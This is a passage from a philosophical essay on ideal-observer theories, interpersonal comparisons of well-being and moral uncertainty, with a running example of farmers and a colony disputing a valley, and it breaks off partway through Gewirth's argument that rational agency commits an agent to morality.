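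In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls removes much more. The parties behind his veil know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, attitude to risk or idea of a good life. Since they don't know what they want, Rawls has to supply a preference, and he assumes that they want more "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Nagel objected in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that these goods are not equally useful for every plan, and that they suit individualistic lives better than lives that depend on a certain kind of shared society. The colony might have no use for income. This is a problem for anyone who wants to extend Rawls's method to every agent, though hardly a criticism of Rawls, who was looking for principles for human societies.

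### A judge with preferences and a judge without

Suppose two agents disagree about whether X or Y should happen, and an impartial judge knows all the non-moral facts. If the judge has no disposition, such as a preference or a feeling, that favours either outcome, the facts alone give it no ground for a verdict. If it does have one, there could be a second judge, equally informed and impartial, whose dispositions favour the other outcome. Anyone who treats the first judge's verdict as authoritative privileges that judge's dispositions over the second's, and neither information nor impartiality explains why.

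Bernard Williams makes a similar point about Firth's observer in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). An observer that is merely impartial has no reason to choose anything. Unless it also has some benevolent motive, it might as well frustrate as many preferences as possible, which it could do impartially.

Hare's theory, if it works, avoids the dilemma, because understanding other agents is enough to give the archangel preferences. Williams replies that a cruel person may understand suffering as well as a sympathetic one, and that this understanding is part of what distinguishes cruelty from indifference. Hare can answer that a torturer who fully understands his victim's pain wants it to stop in the imaginary case where he is the victim. But the torturer can admit this and carry on, unless he also accepts that the imaginary case counts as much as the real one. Hare thought the logic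 of "ought" commits him to this, but admitted that a torturer who declines to make moral judgements contradicts nobody.

One could also make the judge benevolent and defend that choice openly. Most people would think a benevolent judge better than a malevolent one. But benevolence can mean giving agents what they want, making them happy or making their lives excellent, and these aims can favour different plans for the valley. Alternatively, the judge could be moved by a true belief about which outcome is better. Its dispositions would then no longer be arbitrary, but it would just be unusually good at detecting which outcome is already better. We would need another account of what makes that outcome better.

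### Equally ideal observers

The dilemma loses its force if every ideal judge would react the same way. Richard Brandt doubted this in a 1955 reply to Firth. Firth's description does not specify the observer's upbringing, so two observers could meet all his conditions and still react differently to the same act.

Brandt had some evidence from his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona. In *Ethical Theory* (1959) he reports that Hopi children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and that adults did not object. He looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel less pain than other people suppose, but found none. The evidence is rather thin. Michele Moody-Adams later argued that outsiders can rarely establish that two groups agree on all the relevant facts. Also, no Hopi or American adult has imagined the bird's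 experience as vividly as Firth requires.

Suppose "wrong" means that every ideal observer would disapprove, and "permissible" means that none would. If ideal observers would disagree about rough play with birds, Firth's definition has the odd result that such play is neither wrong nor permissible. This ethics could still be universal, since it would leave the same questions unanswered for everyone, but it would offer little guidance wherever feelings differ. Firth could add conditions until the disagreement disappeared, such as a certain tenderness towards animals, but then his own view of rough play with birds would have determined the answer.

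The disagreement is likely to be wider between species. Firth's observer is normal in other respects, but a normal human and a normal member of the colony may feel very differently about drought. Choosing either as the model for the observer decides much about the valley before anyone looks at the facts.

### Knowing every life from the inside

Three philosophers have questioned whether a judge could have all the information. They were criticising the related view that what is good for someone is what that person would want with full and vivid information. Their objections apply even more clearly to a judge who has to grasp every agent's life.

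David Velleman argues in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that there is no neutral way to present the facts. A chart of water depths and a film of a family leaving its farmhouse can show the same flood, but a viewer may react to them differently. Presenting the facts in every possible way doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the order and how long to spend on each.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel considers a judge who learns what lives are like by living them. If it lives them one after another, the earlier ones change how it experiences the later ones. A villager's contentment, for example, may depend on never having known anything else, so a judge who had already lived other lives could not feel it. If the judge instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, it would have to compare memories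 formed under conflicting values, and there is little reason to trust its reaction to recovering so many at once.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that appreciating a life requires certain character traits. Someone may need to be devout to appreciate a life of prayer, and restless to appreciate a life of exploration. A mind with all the necessary traits would not have a single coherent point of view, and it might differ so much from any actual person that the person would have no obvious reason to follow its preferences.

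These objections count mainly against a judge that ranks every possible life. We can know that starvation is worse than a boring afternoon without having lived as both a monk and an explorer. For harder comparisons, a defender could suppose that the judge's mind has none of our limits, but a mind that can consider billions of lives at once is no longer normal in Firth's sense, and we have little idea how it would react.

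### Preferring to be someone else

The most exact theory of how an impartial observer compares lives begins with Harsanyi's veil. Behind the veil, the observer has to decide whether it would rather be agent A in situation X or agent B in situation Y. This kind of preference is called an extended preference.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) explains the idea with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Their preferences show which meal is better for each, but not whether Makena with meat is better off than Laurence with fish. If Makena also prefers being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish, that preference provides a comparison between them. If she also ranks gambles over such lives, her ranking can yield a utility function for comparing the sizes of their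 gains. This approach appeals to people who think well-being consists in getting what one prefers, since they cannot compare two people's well-being by how much pleasure each feels.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can have such preferences. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, deciding whether she would rather have been Cleopatra or Shakespeare. Harsanyi asks her to imagine having all of each person's attributes. But nobody born centuries earlier could have been Sue, so she is comparing two impossibilities. She could leave out the attributes she couldn't have had, but these may affect how well the lives went. Or she could treat the lives as stories, but people may prefer a story about a short and ruinous life that they would hate to live. If temporary amnesia made her unsure who she was, both lives would seem possible,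 but she would also lose the self-knowledge that a well-informed preference requires.

Greaves and Lederman think the doubt is misplaced. They borrow a case from the philosopher John Perry, who was in a supermarket and knew that somebody was spilling sugar. He straightened the sack in his own cart only when he realised that *he* was the one making the mess. Any theory of belief has to distinguish thinking of someone as oneself from thinking of that person by name, and the same distinction makes sense of wanting to be Cleopatra. To want this, Sue doesn't have to imagine a world in which Sue Dean and Cleopatra are the same person. Nor does she need amnesia, since people often want things they know they cannot have, as when someone with an incurable illness wants to be well.

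This reply doesn't answer Adler's further objection that a spectator might prefer one life to another for reasons unrelated to well-being. Someone might rather be a poor but honest clerk than a rich swindler without thinking that the clerk is better off. Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. His spectators care about the people in question instead of imagining becoming them, and they rank lives partly by what they want for each person out of that concern and partly by their own judgements about who is better off. He also drops Harsanyi's assumption that all spectators agree. But as Greaves and Lederman point out, a judgement that one person is better off than another is a belief and not a preference, so it cannot make the comparison true if well-being depends on preferences alone, though this needn't be a problem for other theories of well-being.

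### Harsanyi's argument that everyone would agree

If everyone had the same extended preferences, it wouldn't matter who the observer was. Harsanyi argued that everyone does have the same ones, if we describe the alternatives fully enough. Suppose one person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, while another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi proposed adding whatever caused this difference, in their genes or upbringing, to the description of each life. Since the same laws of psychology apply to everyone, he thought the two people would then have no remaining cause to disagree.

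Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, locates the mistake with a simple case. Suppose a person aged t gets c units of comfort and e units of excitement, and the following function represents their preferences between the two:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Comfort matters more to this person with age. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from about 3.89 at age 50 to 3.93 at age 60. Multiplying U by 100/t gives another function, V, which represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age, but V falls from about 7.78 to 6.55 over the same decade. Neither change shows whether the person likes ageing, because age is a cause of these preferences and not one of the things the person ranks.

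Harsanyi's universal function has the same structure. It includes every cause of anyone's preferences, so it is the same for everybody. But it contains a separate ranking of lives for each combination of causes, and the causes that formed a judge's values still influence the judge whichever lives are being compared. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He cares about this now, though he knows he wouldn't if he were an adviser. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference for similar reasons.

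Another argument for agreement seems more promising. If I had all of A's characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so A's life would be exactly as good for me as it is for A. The same is true for you. So if each of us prefers whatever would be better for us, we must rank A's and B's lives the same way. Broome accepts everything except the last step. My preference cannot be what makes A better off than B. At most, the preferences of rational and well-informed people might track who is better off, and he doubts that either he or the financial adviser is irrational or badly informed. They weigh goods differently, and he thinks no objective scale ranks every pair of lives. He is still sure that some comparisons between people are true, but thinks they must be based on something other than preferences.

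### Olga, Neil and a trilemma

Disagreement between judges causes trouble even when they agree about a lot. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Olga values scholarship and Neil values high earnings. A bank would pay Olga more than Neil, while a university would give Neil a better post than Olga. Each of them ranks four lives, Olga's and Neil's at the bank and at the university, in which Olga keeps her own tastes and Neil keeps his.

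| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga's ranking | Neil as academic | Olga as academic | Olga as banker | Neil as banker |
| Neil's ranking | Olga as banker | Neil as banker | Neil as academic | Olga as academic |

If well-being is getting what one prefers, Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, and Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic. If unanimous preferences also settle who is better off, then Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, and Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic. These comparisons form a cycle in which Olga as an academic is better off than Olga as a banker, who is better off than Neil as a banker, who is better off than Neil as an academic, who is better off than Olga as an academic.

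The cycle would disappear if everyone had to accept each person's ranking of that person's own possible lives. Olga would then have to agree that, with Neil's tastes, being a banker is better. But if being rational and informed means only having consistent preferences and the relevant facts, nothing requires her to agree. She may think so little of a banker's values that she wants them frustrated even in the case where she has them herself. So under this standard, the theory can avoid the cycle only by overriding somebody's preferences about their own life or a preference that everyone shares, which defeats its purpose.

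Under a stricter standard, one life is at least as good as another only if every rational and informed person ranks it at least as high. Olga must then accept Neil's view of his own lives. But if two such people strictly disagree about a pair of lives, each ranking a different life higher, then neither life is at least as good as the other, and the two are incomparable. In a country of any size, people are likely to disagree in this way about almost every pair of lives belonging to different people. A single rational person who considered education a curse could prevent a well-educated person from counting as better off than an otherwise similar person with less schooling.

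A still stricter standard requires rational preferences to match the facts about who is better off exactly, so that everyone agrees. Greaves and Lederman find this consistent but unattractive. Robert's ideally rational preferences could then depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no concern for her, because they must agree with hers. Idealisation might also change Robert's deepest values, and it is then unclear why satisfying the new ones would be good for him as he is. The theory is also circular, since one life is better because rational people prefer it, and people are rational partly because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by what rational people believe, and then counting people as rational only if their mathematical beliefs are true.

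The trilemma is a problem only for theories that base comparisons entirely on preferences. Hedonists can ignore it, and so can anyone who treats the strength of a desire as a basic fact that can be compared between agents. Greaves and Lederman think this second view deserves more attention. But both approaches rely on something other than what an impartial observer would prefer.

### Combining the judges

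One could accept that judges differ and combine their extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman show in *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016) that this leads back to Arrow's problem. Adler proposes that one life is at least as good as another only when every judge ranks it at least as high. His rule never overrides any judge, but it leaves almost every comparison between different people unsettled.

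Other rules with a few natural features have the same weakness. Greaves and Lederman require a reasonable variety of possible preferences, respect for strict unanimity, a transitive "better than" relation and Arrow's independence condition. The rule need not rank every pair of lives or handle every conceivable set of preferences. It must treat the judges equally, though it may give Annie's preferences more weight when the lives are Annie's if it does the same for Ben when the lives are Ben's. They prove that any such rule gives every judge a veto, so that if one judge strictly prefers one life to another, the rule cannot rank the other as better. Using utilities instead of rankings doesn't remove the veto while the independence condition is in place, because each judge's scale is arbitrary.

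They therefore advise anyone who wants to keep extended preferences to give up independence. A Borda count would then be possible, but it relies on each life's position in a judge's ranking. Anyone willing to treat positions as comparable could compare the positions in people's ordinary preferences and would not need extended ones. They find the Kemeny–Young rule more promising. For each possible overall ranking, it counts the pairs of lives that the ranking and each judge order differently, then selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements in total. Suppose two judges share Olga's ranking and one has Neil's. Olga's ranking has 4 disagreements in total and Neil's has 8, and no other ranking has fewer than 4, so the rule selects Olga's.

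In this simple form, the rule implies that Neil is better off as an academic, although he would rather be a banker. With a second judge like Neil and only one like Olga, the result would reverse. Greaves and Lederman recommend looking for a version that uses utilities, but admit they don't have one. Any such rule also needs a list of judges. If the farmers and the colony have different extended preferences, a comparison between them may depend on how many of each are on the list, which an impartial observer was supposed to make irrelevant.

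### Views from somewhere

Some critics think it was a mistake to look for a standpoint outside all others. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, Williams imagines that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted extraterrestrials arrive and conclude that the world would be better without us. He thinks a human being who is tempted to agree should be asked which side they are on. For Williams, there is no cosmic point of view from which human concerns matter or fail to matter, so people who give special weight to human beings are not making a mistake about their cosmic importance. His example is persuasive about what human beings would have reason to do, but it doesn't show that the visitors are wrong. The visitors could presumably also ask one another which side they are on.

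Iris Marion Young criticizes the ideal of impartiality on political grounds. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she argues that it tries to reduce many points of view to one by setting aside the details of people's situations, their feelings and their attachments. She thinks no one can really do this, so those who claim to have done it tend to present a dominant group's outlook as everybody's. An official who considers himself neutral may then see no need to listen to the people his decision affects. This is a good reason to distrust people who claim to speak for the ideal observer, but it is less clearly a reason to reject the ideal, because presenting a dominant group's outlook as everybody's seems to be a form of partiality.

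In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Donna Haraway calls the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick". She considers relativism, which treats all views as equally good, a version of the same trick, because the relativist also claims to stand nowhere in particular. On her account, people are objective when they admit where they are looking from and take responsibility for what they claim to see. She adds that the views of oppressed people need criticism too.

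Nagel defends a more modest view than the one Haraway attacks. He describes objectivity as a matter of degree and uses physics as an example of how far it can go. People first notice that things cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies. They then infer that those things have a nature that may not resemble how they appear, and finally they describe that nature without relying on any particular sense. Creatures with quite different senses could share the resulting theory if they could follow the mathematics.

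We need a different method to understand minds, because leaving out how things appear to a mind would leave out the mind itself. We begin by thinking of our own point of view as one among many, and use imagination to grasp the others. Imagination works fairly well for other humans, but we may have strong evidence that animals very unlike us have experiences without any prospect of imagining what those experiences are like. Nagel thinks we can still form a general idea of experience that includes theirs, though it will always be incomplete.

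If objectivity comes in degrees, some judges can be more objective than others even though the idea of a perfect observer fails. A judge who has learned about the villagers' fishing and the colony's need for dry ground has a less partial view of the valley than a farmer who knows only about wheat. Young and Haraway could accept this, and might add that the judge should learn these things from the villagers and the colony. But judges can't always be ranked by objectivity. One may understand the farmers better and another the colony, and two judges who are both largely detached from their own perspectives may still weigh food against drought differently.

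### Origin, bias and authority

Every judge's standpoint has a history, but that alone doesn't make the judge's verdicts biased. A surveyor who learned trigonometry in an invading army can still measure a valley correctly, and others can check the result with their own instruments. The charge of bias also presupposes that there are correct verdicts, since a biased verdict is one that systematically departs from the correct one. A critic who thinks there are no correct verdicts can say only that other judges would reach different ones.

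The origin of a moral judgment can still be evidence about whether to trust it. Adam Smith noticed that the ancient Greeks let parents abandon newborn babies to die, and that even Plato and Aristotle accepted this. He blamed long custom. His explanation is convincing partly because people with similar feelings but different customs were horrified by the practice. We can test other judgments in the same way. If judges with very different upbringings, bodies and interests all condemn drowning a family for amusement, no single judge's history explains the verdict. But if replacing Olga with Neil changes the verdict, their histories probably do explain it. Agreement among humans is weaker evidence than it looks because common ancestry might explain it, so the colony's opinion would be a better test.

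Even an unbiased judge might lack authority. Joe Carlsmith raises this doubt in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), which examines the view that an agent should value what an idealised version of it would value. One can idealise an agent by adding facts, lengthening the reflection, or changing the order in which the arguments arrive, and the resulting versions may disagree. The agent's present values might favour one method, but then the agent is partly choosing the result rather than discovering it. There may be no further fact about which method is right. Carlsmith still sees good reason to take the advice of a wiser version of oneself seriously, since it may notice mistakes that one would be glad to correct. But he thinks people may eventually have to decide for themselves which idealised version to trust.

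The doubt is greater when the idealised judge is no one in particular. Carlsmith's agent at least shares a starting point with its wiser selves, but the colony has no starting point in common with an observer who has full information and normal human feelings. The colony may regard that observer's verdict as information about human beings.

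## Who judges between rival moral theories

Suppose the farmers and the colony give up on ideal observers and ask a judge to apply whichever moral theory is true. After studying the theories, she is 60 per cent confident that only the welfare of living beings matters, in which case the farmers should flood the valley for the harvest. She is 40 per cent confident that the living have strong duties to the dead, in which case the burial ground should stay dry. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. She has to weigh two theories, much as earlier judges had to weigh two agents.

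The best-known proposal treats uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about the weather. For each option, the judge multiplies the value each theory gives it by her credence in that theory (how confident she is that it is true) and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total. Advocates call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, and William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend it at book length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

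Its main attraction is that it takes account of how much is at stake. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes someone who is 60 per cent confident that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent confident that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. It seems sensible for this person to order the vegetables.

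In the valley, the calculation might go as follows.

| | Flood | Leave dry |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest theory (60%) | 10 | 0 |
| Graves theory (40%) | 0 | 10 |
| Expected value | 6 | 4 |
| Expected value with the graves theory's numbers doubled | 6 | 8 |

Flooding scores higher in the third row, but leaving the valley dry does in the fourth. Yet doubling the graves theory's numbers only rescales them and doesn't change the theory. Any multiplier above 1.5 reverses the advice, and neither theory determines the multiplier.

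Sometimes two theories overlap enough to suggest a common unit. A utilitarian theory that counts only humans and one that counts all animals can plausibly agree on the value of a human's happiness. But using an overlap to compare theories can also give one of them far too much weight. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider total utilitarianism and average utilitarianism, which divides total well-being by the number of people. If the two theories agree about worlds with one person, then in a world of eight billion an extra unit of happiness counts eight billion times as much on the total theory as on the average theory. Even someone nearly certain of the average theory would almost always have to follow the total one when population size is at issue. If the theories agree about worlds with 10^100 people instead, the average theory dominates.

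### An equal say for theories

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose rescaling every moral theory's values to have the same variance. One of their arguments is geometrical. With two options, a theory is a point on a graph whose axes show the value of each option. Theories on the diagonal assign both options equal value, so they have no influence on the choice. A theory's influence grows with its distance from the diagonal, which is proportional to the standard deviation of its values, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. This assumes that straight-line distance is the right measure. Other measures would equalise the range, or the average distance from the median. They admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct, but their second argument, based on voting power, also supports equalising variance.

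If the judge equalised variance over just the two plans for the valley, every decision would have equal stakes on both theories, and the more probable theory would always determine the choice. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore prefer to use all the choices an agent might face, weighted by how likely she initially thought she was to face them. Suppose that over all these choices the standard deviation is 20 on the harvest theory and 5 on the graves theory, before any doubling. Flooding the valley is half a standard deviation better on the harvest theory, and leaving it dry is two standard deviations better on the graves theory. Flooding therefore has an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and leaving it dry has one of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Doubling the graves theory's numbers no longer matters, because its standard deviation doubles too.

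This solves the problem of units but, as with agents, the verdict depends on which alternatives are on the list. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that a problem like Arrow's returns here, because no normalisation that respects unanimity can be independent of irrelevant alternatives unless one theory acts as a dictator.

It is also unclear why theories should have an equal say. A judge can hardly be unfair to a theory in the way he can be unfair to the farmers, and more may really be at stake on some theories than on others. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree with one another about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare. They think equal say may still be a good basis for deciding what to do when no true comparison exists.

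### Credence without theories

Jennifer Rose Carr argued in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) that the difficulty comes from distributing credence among whole theories. An agent can instead distribute it among narrower hypotheses about value and maximise expected value without comparing theories. The judge might, for example, consider how many harvests are worth losing to save the graves.

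*Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that there is a way to put Carr's method into practice, but objects that the judge would still have to justify her comparisons of value. A simple case shows how this problem can remain. Suppose the judge thinks the graves are equally likely to be worth four harvests or a quarter of one. Measured in harvests, the graves' expected value is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 2.125, so she should save them. Measured in graves, the harvest's expected value is also 2.125, so she should flood them. In the first calculation, a harvest is worth the same on both hypotheses, while in the second, the graves are. She needs a reason to hold one value fixed rather than the other, and the hypotheses about their ratio don't provide one.

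### Favourites and delegates

The judge could avoid comparing values by acting on the theory she finds most probable, but the result would depend on how she counts theories. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine someone with 10 per cent credence in egoism and 90 per cent in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions at 9 per cent each. Egoism is then the single most probable theory, so this person must do what egoism requires even when all ten versions of utilitarianism forbid it.

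Another of their cases shows how far the rules can diverge. Kira is choosing dinner, and her credences are as follows.

| Theory | Kira's credence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

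Kira's most probable theory requires the pork pie. The linguine is the meal most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably favour the curry, since she loses only a little pleasure by choosing it and risks no serious wrong.

Newberry and Ord favour a moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) proposed as a metaphor and did not think literally correct. Each theory has delegates in proportion to Kira's credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote, so even a large delegation has a reason to compromise with a small one. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk that a lottery would choose something almost everybody opposes. Newberry and Ord expect this parliament to choose the curry as well. They admit that it can produce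 majority cycles like the one over the three plans for the valley, and that its decisions may depend on whether the delegates consider one meal or a whole lifetime of choices.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt formalize the bargaining with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. The formula takes each option's gain on each theory, compared with what happens if the theories' representatives fail to agree. It raises each gain to the power of the credence in that theory, then multiplies the results. The option with the highest product wins. Suppose the farmers could build a dyke around the graves and flood the rest of the valley, and that on each theory this plan is worth 7 and failure to agree is worth 0. The dyke's product is then 7^0.6 × 7^0.4 = 7, while flooding everything and leaving the valley dry both have a product of 0. Doubling the graves theory's numbers multiplies every product by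 2^0.4, which leaves their order unchanged, so the formula works without a common unit.

But someone has to decide what happens if the representatives fail to agree. If the valley stays as it is, the graves theory's representatives already have everything they want and will reject the dyke. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no fact that settles what would happen, since no one is really bargaining. They also find that the method can give different advice about two decisions depending on whether one considers them separately or together. They tentatively conclude that the method is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

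### What happens to an absolute prohibition

None of these rules is neutral towards a theory that prohibits some acts whatever the consequences. If breaking the prohibition is infinitely bad, then even a tiny credence in the theory outweighs every finite good. A very large finite value can have almost the same effect. Suppose lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. With a credence of one in a million in this view, a lie is still as bad in expectation as losing 10^94 lives. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) calls this the problem of fanaticism and traces it to the ordinary theory of expected value.

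Giving every theory the same range of value doesn't solve the problem. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe Sophie, who could lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is worse than ten billion lives of agony. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. At 1 per cent credence, the lie is as bad in expectation as 100 million such lives, so she must tell the truth.

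Variance normalisation reduces the weight of such a ban by an amount that depends on how often the ban applies. Suppose a theory has only two levels of value, permitted and forbidden. If half of all options are forbidden, a forbidden act is 2 standard deviations worse than a permitted one. If only one in a hundred is forbidden, it is about 10 standard deviations worse. Either way, a large enough benefit can outweigh the ban, which an absolutist denies. Carr's method seems to face the same difficulty, because it must also assign an amount of value to breaking the ban.

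A parliament gives the absolutists delegates but requires them to bargain. If they accept one lie in return for votes against ten others, they treat lying as something to minimise, whereas many absolutists think nobody may lie even to prevent more lies. Acting on the most probable theory keeps a ban absolute if that theory includes it and ignores the ban otherwise, so Kira's 20 per cent credence in the ban on pork has no influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also acknowledge that neither their method nor the usual ways of maximising expected choiceworthiness can accommodate theories that reject expected utility, such as one that judges a gamble by its worst outcome.

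### A rule for choosing the rule

Kira could now be unsure which of these rules to follow, and the pie, the linguine and the curry each have a rule in their favour. A rule for choosing among the rules might help, but philosophers could dispute that rule too, along with every further rule proposed to settle the dispute.

One reply is that the regress stops at rationality, because the theories disagree about morality, while the higher rule is about how an agent can be rational given its doubts. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* similarly describes the "ought" of moral uncertainty as subjective, meaning that it depends on the agent's limited information. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a doubt about whether this "ought" is purely rational. Someone who doesn't care about morality also ought, in some sense, to avoid a serious risk of doing wrong, although taking the risk may not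 frustrate anything that person wants. People also disagree about rationality, including how much weight to give tiny chances of enormous losses, which is one of the points on which the higher rules differ.

The reply is more convincing as an account of how deliberation ends. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but demands a further premise that the conclusion follows from them. It then demands another about that premise, and so on, and never draws the conclusion. A reasoner must at some point take a step that she has not justified beforehand. So Kira can reasonably apply a rule without first proving that she should, though this doesn't show that she has applied the right one.

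The regress might also converge. Suppose one rule puts flooding 2 points ahead of leaving the valley dry, and another puts it 6 points behind. At the next level, each rule averages the two verdicts but gives 60 per cent of the weight to its own. The results are −1.2 and −2.8. Another round gives −1.84 and −2.16, and further rounds approach −2, so the valley should stay dry. Philip Trammell has proved that sequences like this converge under fairly general conditions. But the verdicts must be on a common numerical scale, and each rule must give some weight to the other's verdict at each level. If each rule repeats its own verdict, the gap stays at 8 points at every level. So convergence helps someone whose rules already share these features.

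Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that an agent's moral uncertainty calls for a higher rule. On their view, if Sophie may lie to the murderer, her confidence in the ban on lying doesn't change that. This fits well with a universal objective ethics, whose standards don't depend on what anyone believes. It doesn't help Sophie find out what those standards are, but a criterion of rightness that nobody can compute doesn't either.

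The usual objection is that people who ignore their moral doubts seem reckless. The diner who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that eating meat is wrong, but eats it anyway for a slightly nicer dinner, seems open to criticism even if eating meat turns out to be fine. Weatherson's side can answer that a good person cares about the animals, rather than about complying with whichever theory is true. That is a fair point about motives, but the diner doubts whether the animals matter that much. If eating meat is fine, it seems best to say both that the meal was permissible and that the diner took a risk a conscientious person would have avoided. Only the second judgement needs a higher rule, at least a rough one, and that rule might itself be part of the true ethics.

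### Moral Twin Earth

So far, the competing theories have all been about what agents ought to do. If the colony's word for "ought" means something else, the theories may not be about the same question.

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical structure. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word refers to their liquid and ours refers to H2O, so they don't contradict us if they say "Water isn't H2O". Some moral realists, notably Richard Boyd, gave a similar account of moral words. They held that "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates how people use the word, just as contact with H2O regulates our use of "water".

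In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to Boyd's account by imagining a planet they called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that some consequentialist theory describes the property that regulates our use of moral words. On Moral Twin Earth, a different property regulates them, one described by a theory of duties, perhaps because its people feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less. They use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise one another. On Boyd's account, their words refer to different properties from ours, so if we call an act right and they call it wrong, both statements can be true. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly a real disagreement, unlike the apparent one about water, and conclude that Boyd's account is mistaken.

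The argument depends on that intuition, and a defender of Boyd can explain the intuition differently. The farmers plan to flood the valley and the colony plans to keep it dry, and the plans can't both succeed. That conflict is worth arguing about even if each side's moral statements are true in its own language. But this defence offers little to a universalist, who wanted a single standard that one of the parties could get wrong. Horgan and Timmons's argument also doesn't affect realists with a different account of what fixes the meaning of moral words.

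### Another community's "ought"

Matti Eklund develops the problem further in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Suppose the colony uses a word, "ought*", to settle what to do, just as the farmers use "ought", but the two words apply to different acts. It is true both that the farmers ought to flood the valley and that they ought* not to. Neither side has made a factual mistake, and both standards apply to every agent whatever that agent wants. This leaves open which standard should guide the decision.

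The answer depends on whether "should" means "ought", the farmers' concept, or "ought*", the colony's. A third term, "really ought", only adds another concept, which could have rivals of its own. The question is hard to state without using one of the disputed concepts. If there are rival concepts like these, an ethics could be universal and true and still have no more authority than another that is also universal and true.

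One solution Eklund explores is that a concept's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. Two concepts with the same role would then refer to the same thing, so either the farmers or the colony must be wrong about the valley. This would rule out the rival concept and support Horgan and Timmons's intuition. The solution would still need an explanation of how a role in deliberation picks out one property from the many that could occupy it.

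Another reply is that some concepts fit the structure of reality better than others. Nelson Goodman's word "grue" applies to things first examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. People who sorted objects into grue and not grue could say many true things, but they would miss a real similarity between emeralds. David Lewis called properties that mark such similarities "natural", and Theodore Sider argues that a description in less natural terms is worse even if every sentence in it is true. Perhaps "ought" marks a real division among acts and "ought*" is like "grue". If words also tend to refer to the most natural property that roughly fits their use, people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth might be talking about the same property after all.

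The natural concept might be the colony's rather than ours. A more serious difficulty is that naturalness makes a concept better for describing and explaining things, while the colony uses "ought*" to decide what to do. A cook who knows that a tomato is botanically a fruit makes no mistake by leaving it out of the fruit salad. The colony could likewise accept that the farmers' concept marks the deeper division among acts and ask why it should give up its dry ground for that. A realist can answer that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that it is no stranger for reality to favour one way of acting than one way of describing. But the colony has accepted every description the realist has offered, so its refusal is irrational only if it has made some mistake in its reasoning.

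## Whether every rational agent is already committed to morality

The colony's refusal to follow the farmers' "ought" would be irrational if it involved a mistake in reasoning, and several philosophers claim to have found one. They argue that any agent that acts for reasons has already accepted something that commits it to morality, so it contradicts itself if it rejects morality. Kant hoped to show something similar. Such an argument would need no outside judge and no measure of anyone's welfare, because it would start from what the colony already accepts.

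### Gewirth's argument from needs to rights

Alan Gewirth gave the most explicit version of this argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Each step is something an agent supposedly has to accept from its own point of view. The agent reasons roughly as follows.

1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I can't succeed in any purpose without freedom and well-being, where well-being includes the life, health and abilities that action requires.
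3. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that other agents ought not to take them away.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
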